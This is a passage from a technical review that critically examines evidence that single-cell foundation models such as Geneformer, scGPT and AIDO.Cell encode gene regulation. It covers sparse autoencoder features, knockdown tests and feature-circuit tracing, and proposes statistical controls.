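In the last two rows, the translator was trained on labels very different from those in the tests, so memorising pairs should have helped much less. Embeddings performed close to chance, but gradients still worked. This is the best evidence for Qi and colleagues' view that the models contain general information about gene pairs that simpler methods miss.

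However, the translator trained on ChIP-seq is tested here almost entirely on STRING and general links, so the result again shows that gradients predict those links, whichever labels the translator was trained on. When the translator was trained on STRING and tested on the other references, the combined method beat embeddings by only 0.009.

### Controls for pairwise regulation

The most direct control for recurring genes would be to remove every test pair in which either gene, or its orthologue, appears in the training data. This is stricter than the benchmark by Song and colleagues, which withholds transcription factors from training but allows their targets to appear in both training and test data. If the combined method kept most of its lead after this removal, the translator would have learned a rule that applies to genes absent from its training data.

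Such a rule could still depend on properties of single genes rather than of the pair. The prediction for one gene may be sensitive to almost any change in the input, and if that gene also has many recorded links, the translator can succeed through degree bias. One could check this by replacing the response of gene *j* to gene *i* with the average response of *j* to all genes and the average effect of *i* on all genes. If the translator did equally well with these averages, it would not be using anything specific to the pair.

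Using simulated cells, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared their scores with the true network and, as a control, with 999 rewired versions that kept each gene's number of incoming and outgoing links. Their measure of each gene's contribution matched the direct links of the true network better than those of any rewired version, which gives a p-value of 0.001, the smallest the test allows.

They then imitated a more realistic case, where an analyst knows only which of the six most responsive genes are direct targets of each perturbed gene. All their scores clearly beat two reasonable controls, one with randomly chosen targets and one with shuffled perturbations. But none did significantly better on the true network than on the rewired ones. The scores identified genes that respond strongly but did not distinguish the direct targets among them. Qi and colleagues' main experiments include no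 comparison with rewired networks, so their method could have the same weakness.

Another control would be to run the same queries on an untrained copy of the foundation model and train a new translator on the responses. Only the pretrained model's improvement over that copy would show the benefit of pretraining. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues included untrained models for a similar reason.

None of these controls tests the direction of regulation. Researchers could test it by taking pairs of TFs in which experiments show that only one regulates the other, and checking whether the translator ranks the correct order above the reverse. The translator can't be trained for this on the STRING links in BEELINE, because they have no direction.

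## What sparse autoencoders find in single-cell models

Similarity scores, classifiers and altered inputs test for relationships that researchers specify in advance, such as the links in TRRUST. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without specifying any relationships. An SAE breaks a model's vectors into features, and researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. If Geneformer has learned something like "targets of GATA1", an SAE might find it without any labels.

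### Superposition

The individual numbers in a model's vectors are hard to interpret because each one tends to change with several unrelated properties of the input. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction instead of its own number.

Suppose a model has only two numbers per gene but has to represent three themes:

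- cell division: (1, 0)
- haemoglobin production: (−0.5, 0.87)
- stress response: (−0.5, −0.87)

If only haemoglobin production is active, the vector is (−0.5, 0.87). Its dot product is 1 with the haemoglobin direction and −0.5 with the other two, so the active theme is easy to identify. If cell division is active as well, their vectors sum to (0.5, 0.87), and the dot products are 0.5 for each of these two themes and −1 for stress. But if all three are active, the sum is (0, 0), the same as if none were. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are active at once.

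Real vectors have many more dimensions, which leaves room for many more directions that interfere with each other only slightly. An SAE looks for such directions by learning to rebuild each vector from a few of them. Researchers developed the method mainly on language models, where it has produced many features with recognisable meanings.

### One gene's vector through the autoencoder

The largest study of this kind in single-cell models is Kendiukhov's atlas of features in Geneformer and scGPT. For Geneformer, Kendiukhov recorded every gene's vector at each layer in 2,000 unperturbed K562 cells, about 4 million vectors per layer, and trained a separate SAE on a million vectors from each layer.

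Take GATA1's vector **x** after layer 11 in one of these cells. It has 1,152 numbers. The SAE subtracts the average vector **m** and computes a score for each of the 4,608 features in its dictionary:

**h** = W_enc (**x** − **m**) + **b**

It then keeps the 32 largest scores and sets the other 4,576 to zero. This step gives the TopK SAE its name. The result, **z**, is the list of features active for GATA1 in this cell. The last step rebuilds the vector:

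**x̂** = W_dec **z** + **m**

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, scaled to length 1, so the reconstruction **x̂** is the average vector plus 32 directions, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts W_enc, **b** and W_dec to minimise the squared error |**x** − **x̂**|².

In a smaller example, the vector is (2.3, 3.5) and the average is (1, 2), so subtracting the average leaves (1.3, 1.5). The dictionary has four features, and the SAE can use only one of them. Each feature's score is the dot product of its direction with (1.3, 1.5).

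| Feature | Direction | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.30 | no |
| B | (0, 1) | 1.50 | no |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.98 | yes |
| D | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.14 | no |

The reconstruction is (1, 2) + 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.19, 3.58), which is close to the original.

A and B together would reconstruct the vector exactly, but would use two features instead of one. If the training data often contain A and B in about this proportion, SAE training can favor learning C, even if the model itself processes A and B separately. The features an SAE learns therefore depend on which combinations are common in the training cells as well as on how the model works.

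In Kendiukhov's atlas, the SAEs reproduce 77% to 85% of the variance in Geneformer's vectors, depending on the layer, and 86% to 94% of the variance in scGPT's. The remaining variance could contain regulatory information that no feature captures.

### From features to names

At first, a feature has only a number, such as F1573. To name it, Kendiukhov lists the 20 genes for which it is most strongly active on average and checks whether they overlap with known gene sets. Most of these sets come from the Gene Ontology (GO), a catalogue of what genes do, and from the pathway databases KEGG and Reactome. The rest come from STRING and TRRUST.

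Suppose 100 of 10,000 genes belong to a cell-division pathway. A random set of 20 genes would contain 0.2 pathway genes on average, and five or more about once in 800,000 draws. If a feature's top 20 genes include five from the pathway, Fisher's exact test gives a very small p-value. Kendiukhov corrects the p-values for the large number of tests and counts a feature as annotated if at least one gene set remains significant.

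Some features are easy to recognise. F1573 in Geneformer's first layer is most active for MKI67, CENPF, TOP2A, CDK1 and AURKB, all well-known genes of dividing cells. The atlas's label for another first-layer feature, "B cell activation", is less convincing. The feature's top genes include SQSTM1 and JAK1, but the SAE was trained only on K562 cells, which resemble red blood cell precursors rather than B cells. Because many genes take part in several processes, a feature's top genes can overlap significantly with the gene set for a process that makes little sense in the cells studied.

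Other studies apply SAEs to one vector per cell, so their features describe cells instead of genes. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, compares cells in which a feature is strongly active with cells in which it is off, then runs a GO test on the genes whose predicted expression differs between the two groups. But if a feature responds to T cells, thousands of genes will differ between the groups, and most of them may have no influence on the feature.

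Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, use a more selective method. For each of ten cells that strongly activate a feature, they find the three most similar cells that do not activate it at all. They replace the activating cell's expression values with those of a similar cell, one gene at a time, and measure how much the feature's activation falls. Activation fell faster when they replaced genes in order of this effect than in order of expression difference. The method identifies genes that drive the feature inside the model, but those genes may not have a causal role in the cell.

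### What the studies found

*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* studies the transformer AIDO.Cell. About 64% of its SAE features had a significant GO annotation, compared with about 34% of the raw numbers in the model's vectors. This is good evidence that SAEs make the vectors easier to interpret. The table compares this result with those of the other studies.

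| Study | Model and vectors | Cells | Features with a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendiukhov | Geneformer, genes, 18 layers | K562 | 45–59% per layer |
| Kendiukhov | scGPT, genes, 12 layers | immune, kidney, lung | 29–34% per layer |
| *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity* | AIDO.Cell, layer 12 | blood | 64% |
| Schuster | multiDGD, whole cells | bone marrow | 82% |
| Schuster | Geneformer, whole cells | bone marrow | 75% |
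| Claye and colleagues | scGPT and scVI, whole cells | immune | just over half |

The percentages are not comparable across rows because the studies use different databases, statistical thresholds and ways of choosing genes. Kendiukhov uses the same procedure for Geneformer and scGPT, but tests one model on a single cancer cell line and the other on three healthy tissues, so a difference in their percentages could come from the models or from the cells.

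Claye and colleagues also asked an immunologist to interpret features without telling them which were SAE features and which were single numbers from the model's vectors. The SAE features were easier to interpret in both scGPT and scVI. One scGPT feature depends on genes such as SPRR1A and KRT13, and the expert linked it to the outer layers of skin-like tissue. The study is small, with one expert and 20 examples of each kind per model, but it does not depend entirely on pathway databases, which have large gaps. Of the 8,000 genes that scVI uses, 5,113 had no biological process assigned to them.

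scGPT's SAE features kept most of the information about cell type. A simple classifier identified seven immune cell types with an accuracy of 0.86 from the features and 0.87 from the model's original vectors. For three phases of the cell cycle, accuracy was only 0.49 from the features and 0.48 from the vectors, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Only eight of the 97 genes that define the phases were in the model's input.

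*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* finds both biological and technical signals among the features of scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer. An earlier preprint of the paper also reports that many features carry information about cell types in several datasets but often fail to combine it into one general representation. If a model represents T cells from two laboratories differently, some of its features that look biological may be specific to one dataset.

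Schuster's simulations are the most relevant to gene regulation because they include known hidden causes. In the simulated cells, a few core programmes pass through layers of batch and cell-type effects before they determine the gene counts. Schuster trained an ordinary autoencoder on the counts and an SAE on its internal vectors. Individual SAE features almost perfectly matched the counts and the hidden variables that directly determined them, but none represented the original programmes.

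This is discouraging for finding TFs, whose activity is similarly hidden behind the RNA counts. The SAE also recovered known variables no better than principal component analysis and two other standard methods. But its features did reflect some of the connections between hidden variables and genes, matching 75% to 95% of the entries in the connection table. Schuster chose the best-matching hidden variable for each feature, so some of that agreement comes from the selection.

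### Names across the layers of Geneformer

In Geneformer's first layer, 59% of features have an annotation. The share falls to 45% in layer 8, rises to 56% in layer 11 and ends at 47% in layer 17. Kendiukhov calls this profile U-shaped and interprets it as a progression from molecular machinery through abstract computation to broader cellular programmes. The decline after layer 11 does not fit a U. In scGPT, the share stays between 29% and 34% across layers, with no clear trend.

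The share may be high in the first layer simply because features there are largely fixed groups of related genes, much like the groups one could read from Geneformer's input-layer vectors. At that point, a gene's vector has been updated with information from other genes only once, so it still mostly encodes which gene it is. Fixed groups can match a pathway very well, but they cannot show what is happening in a particular cell.

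Kendiukhov also tested whether the model uses the features by setting 50 well-annotated features in layer 11 to zero, one at a time, and measuring how the model's outputs changed. The median change was 2.36 times larger for genes in the feature's annotated set than for other genes, and the highest ratio was 114.5.

The later layers evidently respond to these features, but the ratios overstate how specific the response is. Removing a feature directly alters only the vectors of genes for which it was active, and the feature was named after those same genes, so some of the specificity comes from the method itself. The ratio also divides by the average change in all other genes, which can be small because increases and decreases cancel. For the feature with the ratio of 114.5, that average was 0.002.

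Choosing well-annotated features probably helps too. Kendiukhov (2026) found in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* that choosing such features roughly doubled a related measure of biological coherence compared with choosing at random. In scGPT, the median ratio was 0.98, which means no specificity, although Kendiukhov had to give every gene the same expression value in that test.

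### Steering cells and removing batch effects

Researchers can also change a feature and see what the model predicts. To steer a model, they raise or lower the feature's score, which moves the internal vector along the feature's direction **d**:

**x**′ = **x** + (new score − old score) × **d**

The model then completes its calculation from **x**′.

Schuster applied a sparse autoencoder to multiDGD, a smaller model that represents each cell with 20 numbers. One feature was most active along the path of red-cell development. Schuster raised it in early red-cell precursors, blood stem cells and two kinds of immune cell. Different genes changed in each cell type, but the affected processes overlapped strongly. They included ion balance and, as one would hope for red cells, gas transport.

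In AIDO.Cell, raising and lowering a "viral defence" feature changed predicted gene expression in opposite directions. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* presents this symmetry as a sign that the features control the model's output. The features do control the output, but the symmetry adds little evidence of this, because small steps in opposite directions have nearly opposite effects in any smooth function.

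A more ambitious experiment in the same study searched for a small set of features that would make CD4 T cells look like CD8 T cells. It found one, but the result depended on how similarity was measured. *Dissecting AIDO.Cell* (Yanovsky, 2026), a project log on this work, reports that matching the model's internal vectors and matching its predicted expression led to nearly unrelated solutions. At least one of them must therefore be a poor guide to what distinguishes the two cell types, and neither had been tested in real cells.

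Steering seems more immediately useful for batch effects, where the goal is to clean up data rather than discover a mechanism. If some features mainly reflect the laboratory or protocol, researchers can suppress only those. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports that this reduces technical effects while preserving the core biological signal. Steering also has to compete with methods designed for batch correction. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* found that two of these, Harmony and ResPAN, do better than single-cell foundation models used without fine-tuning.

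### 82,525 features are not 82,525 concepts

Kendiukhov reports 82,525 live features (active at least once in a test sample) in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT. Kendiukhov counts each live Geneformer feature as a biological concept and divides the total by the model's 1,152 dimensions to get a "compression ratio" of more than 70.

The total combines features from 18 separate dictionaries, one for each layer. Kendiukhov set each dictionary's size in advance at 4,608 features, or about four per dimension. Of the 82,944 possible features, only 419 never became active, so the count mostly reflects the size of the dictionaries.

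Results from Claye and colleagues show how strongly the count depends on this choice. They trained SAEs of four sizes on the same scGPT vectors from the same immune cells:

| Features available | Features allowed per cell | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 964 |
| 2,000 | 32 | 1,887 |
| 5,000 | 80 | 4,381 |
| 10,000 | 160 | 8,799 |

scGPT did not gain 7,800 concepts between the first row and the last. The language model GPT-2 shows the same dependence with the number of active features held constant. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), live features rose from about 1,530 to 4,850 when the dictionary became four times as large. Schuster's SAE even found 5,318 live features in multiDGD's 20-number vectors, which would be a "compression ratio" of 266.

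Different features can also represent the same concept. Two of the ten most specific features in Geneformer's layer 11 have the same label, "mitotic spindle microtubules", and a theme that appears in several layers is counted once for each layer. Nearly half of the 82,525 features have no annotation, so the evidence doesn't support calling all of them biological concepts.

### What "invisible to SVD" means

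The atlas also states that 99.8% of its features are invisible to singular value decomposition (SVD). Kendiukhov compared each feature with the 50 directions along which its layer's vectors vary most and called it invisible if its cosine similarity with every direction was 0.7 or less. Only 189 features had a similarity above 0.7 with at least one direction.

By this test, virtually all random directions would also be invisible to SVD. In 1,152 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a fixed one has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so it practically never reaches 0.7.

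The result was also close to inevitable for any dictionary of this size. Kendiukhov describes the features as spread almost uniformly over the space. If 4,608 features are spread evenly over 1,152 dimensions, their squared cosine similarities with any one axis add up to 4,608 / 1,152 = 4. Each feature above the 0.7 threshold contributes more than 0.7² = 0.49 to this sum, so at most eight features can align with each axis. With 50 axes, at most 400 features can align, so at least 91% of the dictionary would count as invisible, whatever the model had learned.

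The full SVD has 1,152 directions, and every SAE feature is an exact combination of them. Linear methods can therefore access all the information in the features, although the SAE may make it easier to read. Each feature is a direction, so a linear probe can read it, even though Kendiukhov warns that linear probes may underestimate what a model encodes.

The atlas reports that 98.7% of the enriched gene sets occur only among the "invisible" features. Since those make up 99.8% of all features, almost any property would occur mostly among them. A fairer test would annotate the SVD directions using their top 20 genes and compare the share that receive annotations with the share of SAE features that do, as the AIDO.Cell study did with raw activations.

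### Shared pathways and regulation

Even a reliable pathway label gives little information about which gene regulates which. Suppose a feature is most active for HBB, HBA1 and other genes that red-cell precursors express strongly. The enrichment test would probably return "gas transport", which would be correct. But the feature could exist only because these genes are co-expressed, and HBB and HBA1 are co-expressed without either regulating the other.

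Genes in the same pathway are often co-expressed, so a method that only groups co-expressed genes will find many enriched pathways. A low p-value does not rule this out, because Fisher's test compares the top 20 genes with 20 genes drawn independently at random. The relevant comparison is with other groups of co-expressed genes.

Matches with TRRUST are ambiguous for the same reason. If a feature's top genes include many targets of GATA1, the model might represent GATA1's influence, or it might have grouped genes that GATA1 happens to coordinate. The feature need not involve GATA1 itself. Such matches are also uncommon in the atlas. Kendiukhov found about 336,000 enrichments in Geneformer, but only 2,222 were for a TF's set of targets, at least partly because TRRUST is much smaller than GO or Reactome.

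Separating the two explanations requires experiments that change a TF, so Kendiukhov used knockdown data. Few TFs produced feature responses that matched their known targets.

### Untrained models, raw expression and repeated seeds

Three controls would make it much clearer what the features say about a trained model.

One control is to train the SAE on an untrained copy of the model. A network with random weights still turns different cells into different vectors, so an SAE trained on whole-cell vectors might find features for T cells or red blood cells even if the model was never pretrained. This control is probably easier to pass with single-gene vectors, because an untrained model starts by giving each gene a random vector that contains no information about pathways.

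*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes such a comparison for a small language model. At all ten layers examined, the SAE dictionaries for the trained model had an uneven geometry that was almost absent from the dictionaries for its untrained copy. Training an SAE therefore does not produce that structure by itself. The comparison covers only geometry, so it does not show whether features from the untrained copy could also be given plausible names.

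As a baseline, researchers could train the same kind of SAE directly on the raw expression table and name its features in the same way. If 60% of those features matched a pathway, a similar percentage for a foundation model would be no evidence that the model had added anything. For an atlas of gene vectors, the equivalent baseline would be an SAE trained on each gene's correlations with other genes.

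Neither Kendiukhov nor Claye and colleagues report either control, and Schuster's main experiments do not include them. The abstract on scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer mentions signals that emerge "even in pre-trained models", but the phrase appears to mean models without fine-tuning, not untrained ones.

An SAE starts from random weights, so training it again on the same vectors with a different seed can produce a different dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that, across five types of SAE, including TopK, individual features change with the seed but the broader subspaces they span recur. A named feature that appears in only one run is therefore a weak basis for a biological claim.

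Researchers have only partly tested whether SAEs find the same features in single-cell models when the random seed or the data changes. Schuster retrained SAEs with different seeds and found similar numbers of live features and similar proportions of feature types, but this does not show that the features themselves were the same. Claye and colleagues trained SAEs on two collections of immune cells and matched the most similar features between them. Some pairs had the same interpretation, including one whose top ten genes did not overlap but belonged to the same gene family. Agreement was better for scVI than for scGPT, whose inputs for the two collections had only 250 genes in common.

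The lack of seed controls also affects one of the atlas's findings about Geneformer. Only 2.5% of the features in the first layer closely match a feature in the second, and Kendiukhov concludes that the model rebuilds its biological content at every layer. But each layer's SAE was trained separately. If two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds also shared few features, much of the apparent change between layers would come from the SAEs rather than Geneformer. Kendiukhov trained all the SAEs on Apple desktop or laptop chips, so training a second one for a single layer should be practical.

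## Whether sparse features track regulation

If Geneformer has a feature for the targets of GATA1, that feature should change in cells where an experimenter has silenced GATA1. Kendiukhov's atlas of SAE features includes a test based on this idea. The result is the main basis for the phrase "minimal regulatory logic" in the paper's title.

### The knockdown test

Kendiukhov chose 100 silenced genes from the K562 screen, including 48 TFs with targets in TRRUST, and followed the same steps for each gene:

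1. Run 20 knockdown cells through Geneformer and record every gene's vector after layer 11.
2. Convert the vectors into feature scores with the SAE for that layer.
3. Compare each feature's scores with those from 100,000 gene vectors in unperturbed cells. A feature responds if the difference is statistically significant and larger than 0.5.
4. If the silenced gene is one of the 48 TFs, test whether the top genes of a responding feature include more of its TRRUST targets than expected by chance.

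Of the 100 knockdowns, 92 produced a response in at least one feature. But on average only 2.54 of about 4,600 features responded, and only three TFs produced a response that matched their listed targets. Kendiukhov then repeated the test with SAEs trained half on K562 cells and half on immune, kidney and lung cells.

| SAE training cells | Layer | TFs with a matching response |
|---|---|---|
| K562 | 11 | 3 of 48 (6%) |
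| K562 and three tissues | 0 | 0 of 48 |
| K562 and three tissues | 5 | 4 of 48 (8%) |
| K562 and three tissues | 11 | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| K562 and three tissues | 17 | 1 of 48 (2%) |

Kendiukhov counted a match rate of at least 30% as success. The 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 17% for three matches and 5% to 22% for five, so the small number of TFs is unlikely to explain the shortfall. But these intervals do not account for flaws in the test.

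The 92% may be too high. Twenty cells contain about 40,000 gene vectors, but vectors from the same cell are not independent. If the 20 cells happen to include more dividing cells than the control sample, features for cell division will differ no matter which gene the experimenter silenced. Kendiukhov does not report how many features respond when 20 unperturbed cells go through the same steps.

The number of responding features may be an undercount, because a TF's targets are a small share of the roughly 2,000 genes in each cell's list. The paper does not give the unit of the 0.5 cut-off. If the unit is standard deviations across all the gene vectors, a feature active for 1% of them would fall by only about 0.1 even if it switched off completely.

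### What a perfect representation would score

The match rate depends on TRRUST, which lists only 11 targets for the average TF. It would depend on TRRUST even if Geneformer represented regulation perfectly and the SAE found one feature for each TF, active for exactly that TF's targets in K562.

With 10,000 candidate genes, a random set of 20 would include two or more of those 11 targets about once in 5,000 draws, so finding two of them among a feature's top 20 genes would be convincing evidence of a match. But if the TF really has 200 targets, the top 20 are only a tenth of them and will include 1.1 listed targets on average. The table shows how often the top 20 would include at least two listed targets, assuming they are a random selection of the true targets. The last column is for a TF with only five listed targets that K562 cells express.

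| True targets in K562 | Match rate with 11 listed targets | Match rate with 5 listed targets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 67% |
| 100 | 69% | 26% |
| 200 | 30% | 8% |
| 500 | 7% | 1% |

The real ceiling could be higher, because well-studied targets may also respond most strongly, and some of the 48 TFs have far more than 11 listed targets. It could also be lower, because 20 cells give noisy measurements and some knockdowns have little effect. A rate of 6% is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of the ceiling.

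Researchers could estimate it from the same cells without Geneformer by finding the genes whose expression changed after each knockdown and testing those genes for TRRUST targets. If this also succeeded for only three to five TFs, the low score would reflect the data and the reference list, not the model. Kendiukhov does not report this comparison.

A high score would also have been weak evidence that the features track regulation, because the knockdown changes the cell's RNA, which is Geneformer's input. When GATA1 is knocked down, many red-cell genes fall in the ranked list, so a feature for red-cell genes could respond even if the model had learned no link between GATA1 and those genes.

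### Is Geneformer the bottleneck?

Kendiukhov considered whether the score was low because the SAE was trained on too few kinds of cell or because Geneformer does not represent regulation. The SAEs trained on more tissues did only slightly better, so Kendiukhov concluded that Geneformer is the main limitation.

The control suggests that more varied training cells would not help much, but it leaves other explanations open, such as the small number of cells, the gaps in TRRUST and the design of the SAE. Both SAEs for layer 11 have the same design, and the original one leaves 18% of the variance unexplained. In Schuster's simulations, SAEs missed the hidden programmes behind the gene counts, which shows that the method itself can be the limit. Kendiukhov lists TRRUST's gaps and the single SAE design as limitations, so the abstract's claim of "establishing" the bottleneck is too strong.

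The two SAEs also matched entirely different TFs. The first matched MAX, PHB2 and SRF, and the second matched ATF5, BRCA1, GATA1, NFRKB and RBMX. If the two sets were unrelated, there would be a 71% chance of no overlap. The matches could therefore be false positives, or the test could be so noisy that it finds a different small part of a real signal each time.

Kendiukhov also points out that 64.5% of features in the K562 SAE have a TF among their top 20 genes, compared with 60.5% in the multi-tissue SAE, so a lack of TF features cannot explain the result. But if 5% of the candidate genes are TFs, 64% of random sets of 20 genes would contain at least one, so these percentages are weak evidence that either SAE represents TFs specially.

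In at least one other model, scFoundation, vectors that have not gone through an SAE contain information about knockdowns. *Intermediate Layers Encode Optimal Biological Representations in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared shifts in scFoundation's vectors with measured expression changes in CD4 T cells and found correlations of 0.22 to 0.50. The best layer was the tenth of 12 in resting cells but the sixth in cells 48 hours after stimulation, so a test at a single layer could miss much of this information. These correlations do not show that scFoundation identifies a TF's targets, because the changed expression was part of its input.

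### A test of direction in AIDO.Cell

*Probing regulatory logic* (2026), a post in the log of Yanovsky's project on AIDO.Cell, describes a test of whether a feature's effects run more strongly from a TF to its targets than from the targets to the TF. The test used TBX21, a TF that controls an inflammatory programme in T cells, and a feature whose top genes include TBX21 and several of its targets.

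In 316 CD8 T cells, Yanovsky raised or lowered the feature in TBX21's vector and recorded how the model's output changed for three known targets, CXCR3, IFNG and TNF. Yanovsky then changed the same feature in each target's vector and recorded the output for TBX21. At nearly every strength tested, changing TBX21 affected the targets about as much as changing the targets affected TBX21. Yanovsky concludes that the model seems to represent these genes as a co-expressed group, without encoding which one drives the others.

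The post's stated limitations are that the evidence comes from one TF with three targets, and that changing a feature is not the same as changing TBX21 itself. According to *Project overview*, another post in the log, the work also covers only circulating immune cells and a single model.

Another, more basic problem is that both interventions add the same direction to a vector, and that direction probably means something like "this inflammatory programme is active" wherever it appears. Masked prediction should also lead to equal effects, because it rewards predicting regulators from targets as well as targets from regulators. A model could therefore contain information about which gene regulates which and still show equal effects in this test.

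### Tracing links between features

Features in one layer can affect features in later layers. Kendiukhov mapped these effects in a study that first appeared as a preprint and then, in June 2026, in *Bioinformatics*. The method removes one feature at a time:

1. Run a cell through the model normally and record the vectors at every layer.
2. At the chosen layer, set the feature's score to zero, which removes its contribution from each vector.
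3. Run the remaining layers from the altered vectors.
4. Apply each later layer's SAE to both runs and record the change Δ in every feature.

Over 200 cells, the strength of a link is

*d* = mean of Δ / standard deviation of Δ

Kendiukhov counts a link if *d* is above 0.5 or below −0.5 and the change has the same sign in more than 70% of cells. A feature that falls by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, has *d* = −1.5, and so does one that falls by 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.002. Because *d* measures how consistent a change is, not how large, tiny effects can count as strong links.

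| Model and cells | SAE training cells | Features removed | Links | Negative links | Links with a shared annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer, K562 | K562 | 120 | 52,116 | 80% | 52% |
| Geneformer, K562 | K562 and three tissues | 90 | 8,298 | 80% | 69% |
| Geneformer, three tissues | K562 and three tissues | 90 | 5,098 | 89% | 68% |
| scGPT, three tissues | three tissues | 90 | 31,380 | 66% | 51% |

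There are 96,892 links in total. Kendiukhov calls the negative ones "inhibitory". This is confusing because a negative value means that removing the first feature lowers the second, and biologists would call a gene with this effect an activator.

The last column gives the share of links whose two features have at least one biological label in common, counting only links where both features have labels. In the preprint, Kendiukhov reported about 53% for both models and called this agreement a universal property of biological knowledge. But that figure came from removing only features with especially rich annotations. The agreement looks much less universal in the published version, where the share fell to between 21.5% and 26.3% with 20 features picked at random from the annotated ones.

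Shuffling the labels among features gave 8.5%, so the links still seem to connect related features more often than chance. But the shuffle is a poor baseline for the selected features because it replaces their long label lists with lists of ordinary length. A feature with more than 100 labels will share at least one with many other features, whatever the model does.

The preprint also concludes that the two methods validate each other, but their overlap is almost exactly what two unrelated methods would produce. It reports that 91% to 95% of the features affected by a removal tend to be active together with features in the earlier layer. Among all features in those later layers, 90% to 95% meet the same co-activity criterion.

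### Predicting real knockdowns from the links

Kendiukhov compared the links with experiments by turning them into predictions about genes. If removing feature 1 lowers feature 2, silencing any top gene of feature 1 should lower the expression of every top gene of feature 2. The preprint reports that the predicted direction was right for 56.4% of 282,250 gene pairs in K562 cells, which it describes as marginally above the 50% expected by chance.

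But the chance level is not 50%. In the published version, Kendiukhov notes that about 85% of the predictions are negative, as are 53% to 59% of the measured changes. If 59% of the changes are negative, a method that assigns its signs at random in the same proportions would be right in

0.85 × 0.59 + 0.15 × 0.41 ≈ 56%

of cases. The published version recalculated the accuracy for two cell lines and compared it with this kind of baseline:

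| Gene pairs | Number of pairs | Accuracy | Excess over baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| K562, all | 785,087 | 52.08% | 0.03 |
| RPE1, all | 816,410 | 56.40% | 0.35 |
| K562, with binding evidence | 3,545 | 56.05% | 0.89 |
| RPE1, with binding evidence | 5,009 | 60.27% | 1.03 |

The links therefore give almost no information about whether silencing one gene raises or lowers another's expression. The correction Kendiukhov added removes nearly all of the preprint's apparent success. In the preprint's other result at this level, 36 of 599 silenced genes had significantly more responding genes among their predicted targets than expected, but about 30 would pass the uncorrected 5% threshold by chance.

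The last two rows cover pairs where ChIP-seq shows the first gene's protein binding near the second gene. Kendiukhov says the excess is 10 to 30 times larger for these pairs than for others and interprets this as a weak signal of direct regulation. The ratio is about 30 in K562 but 3 in RPE1. Even if all the pairs were independent, the standard errors would be about 0.8 and 0.7 percentage points, so neither excess is clearly different from zero.

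Binding data give a more positive result when the direction of the effect is ignored. Among the predicted pairs that start from a TF, binding was 2.06 times as common as in the reference overall, compared with a ratio of only 1.12 for TRRUST links. In the reference, 37.5% of all possible pairs count as bound, so about 77% of the predicted pairs were bound. This could reflect regulation, but the selected features mostly involve housekeeping genes, and many TFs bind near such genes in almost any cell. Comparing these genes with others that have equally many bound TFs would help separate the two explanations.

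Kendiukhov also finds that the links differ between cell types, as regulatory links should. B cells and CD4 T cells shared 26% of their combined links, while samples of 50 and 200 K562 cells shared 44%. But the 50 cells were part of the 200, which accounts for some of that agreement. Two separate samples of B cells would provide a fairer baseline.

### Removing every feature in one layer

Tracing only well-annotated features could miss the ones that influence the model most. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) therefore removed each of 4,065 features in Geneformer's layer 5 and measured the effects in three later layers. This produced 1,393,850 links. The average feature had 343, but 72 features had more than 1,000.

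Eight of the 20 most connected features have no annotation. A random 20 would include about nine, because 46% of all the features in the analysis have none. Kendiukhov concludes that unannotated hubs dominate the model and that earlier work missed them, but the hubs are no more likely to lack annotation than other features. They may be highly connected simply because they are active for more genes, which would give their removal more ways to affect later layers.

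Kendiukhov used only 20 cells per feature to make the computation feasible. The paper mentions that this makes small effects harder to detect, but it also makes false links more likely. With 20 cells, *d* passes the 0.5 threshold about 4% of the time when the true average effect is zero, although the consistent-sign rule removes some of these cases. The reported links make up only about 2.5% of the 56 million possible feature pairs, so a substantial share of them could be noise.

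In the same paper, Kendiukhov tested whether features work in combination, which matters for regulation because some genes switch on only when several TFs are present. Kendiukhov removed two or three features at once and divided the combined *d* by the sum of their individual *d* values. The ratios averaged 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets, which Kendiukhov interprets as growing redundancy. There was almost no sign of features that need each other.

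The ratios have a simpler explanation. Suppose that each of *n* removals lowers a later feature by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the effects add up and vary independently between cells. The combined mean is −*n* and the combined standard deviation is √*n*, so *d* is −√*n*. Dividing its size by the sum of the separate values gives

√*n* / *n* = 1 / √*n*

This is 0.71 for pairs and 0.58 for triplets, very close to the reported ratios, even though nothing in the example is redundant. The measure would also miss many cases where features reinforce each other. Comparing the average changes without dividing by the standard deviation would avoid the problem.

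### Transcoder circuits in Cell2Sentence

In *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) used transcoders to trace circuits in Cell2Sentence, a language model that receives a cell as a sentence of gene names ordered by expression. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a set of sparse features, but it learns to predict the output of a layer's feed-forward block from the block's input instead of reconstructing a vector.

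The contribution of feature *i* to feature *j* in a later layer is then

activity of *i* × (output direction of *i* · input direction of *j*)

Only the first factor depends on the cell, because the transcoders' weights fix the second. Researchers can therefore separate the model's general connections from what is active in a particular cell. Effects that pass between genes through attention need an additional calculation.

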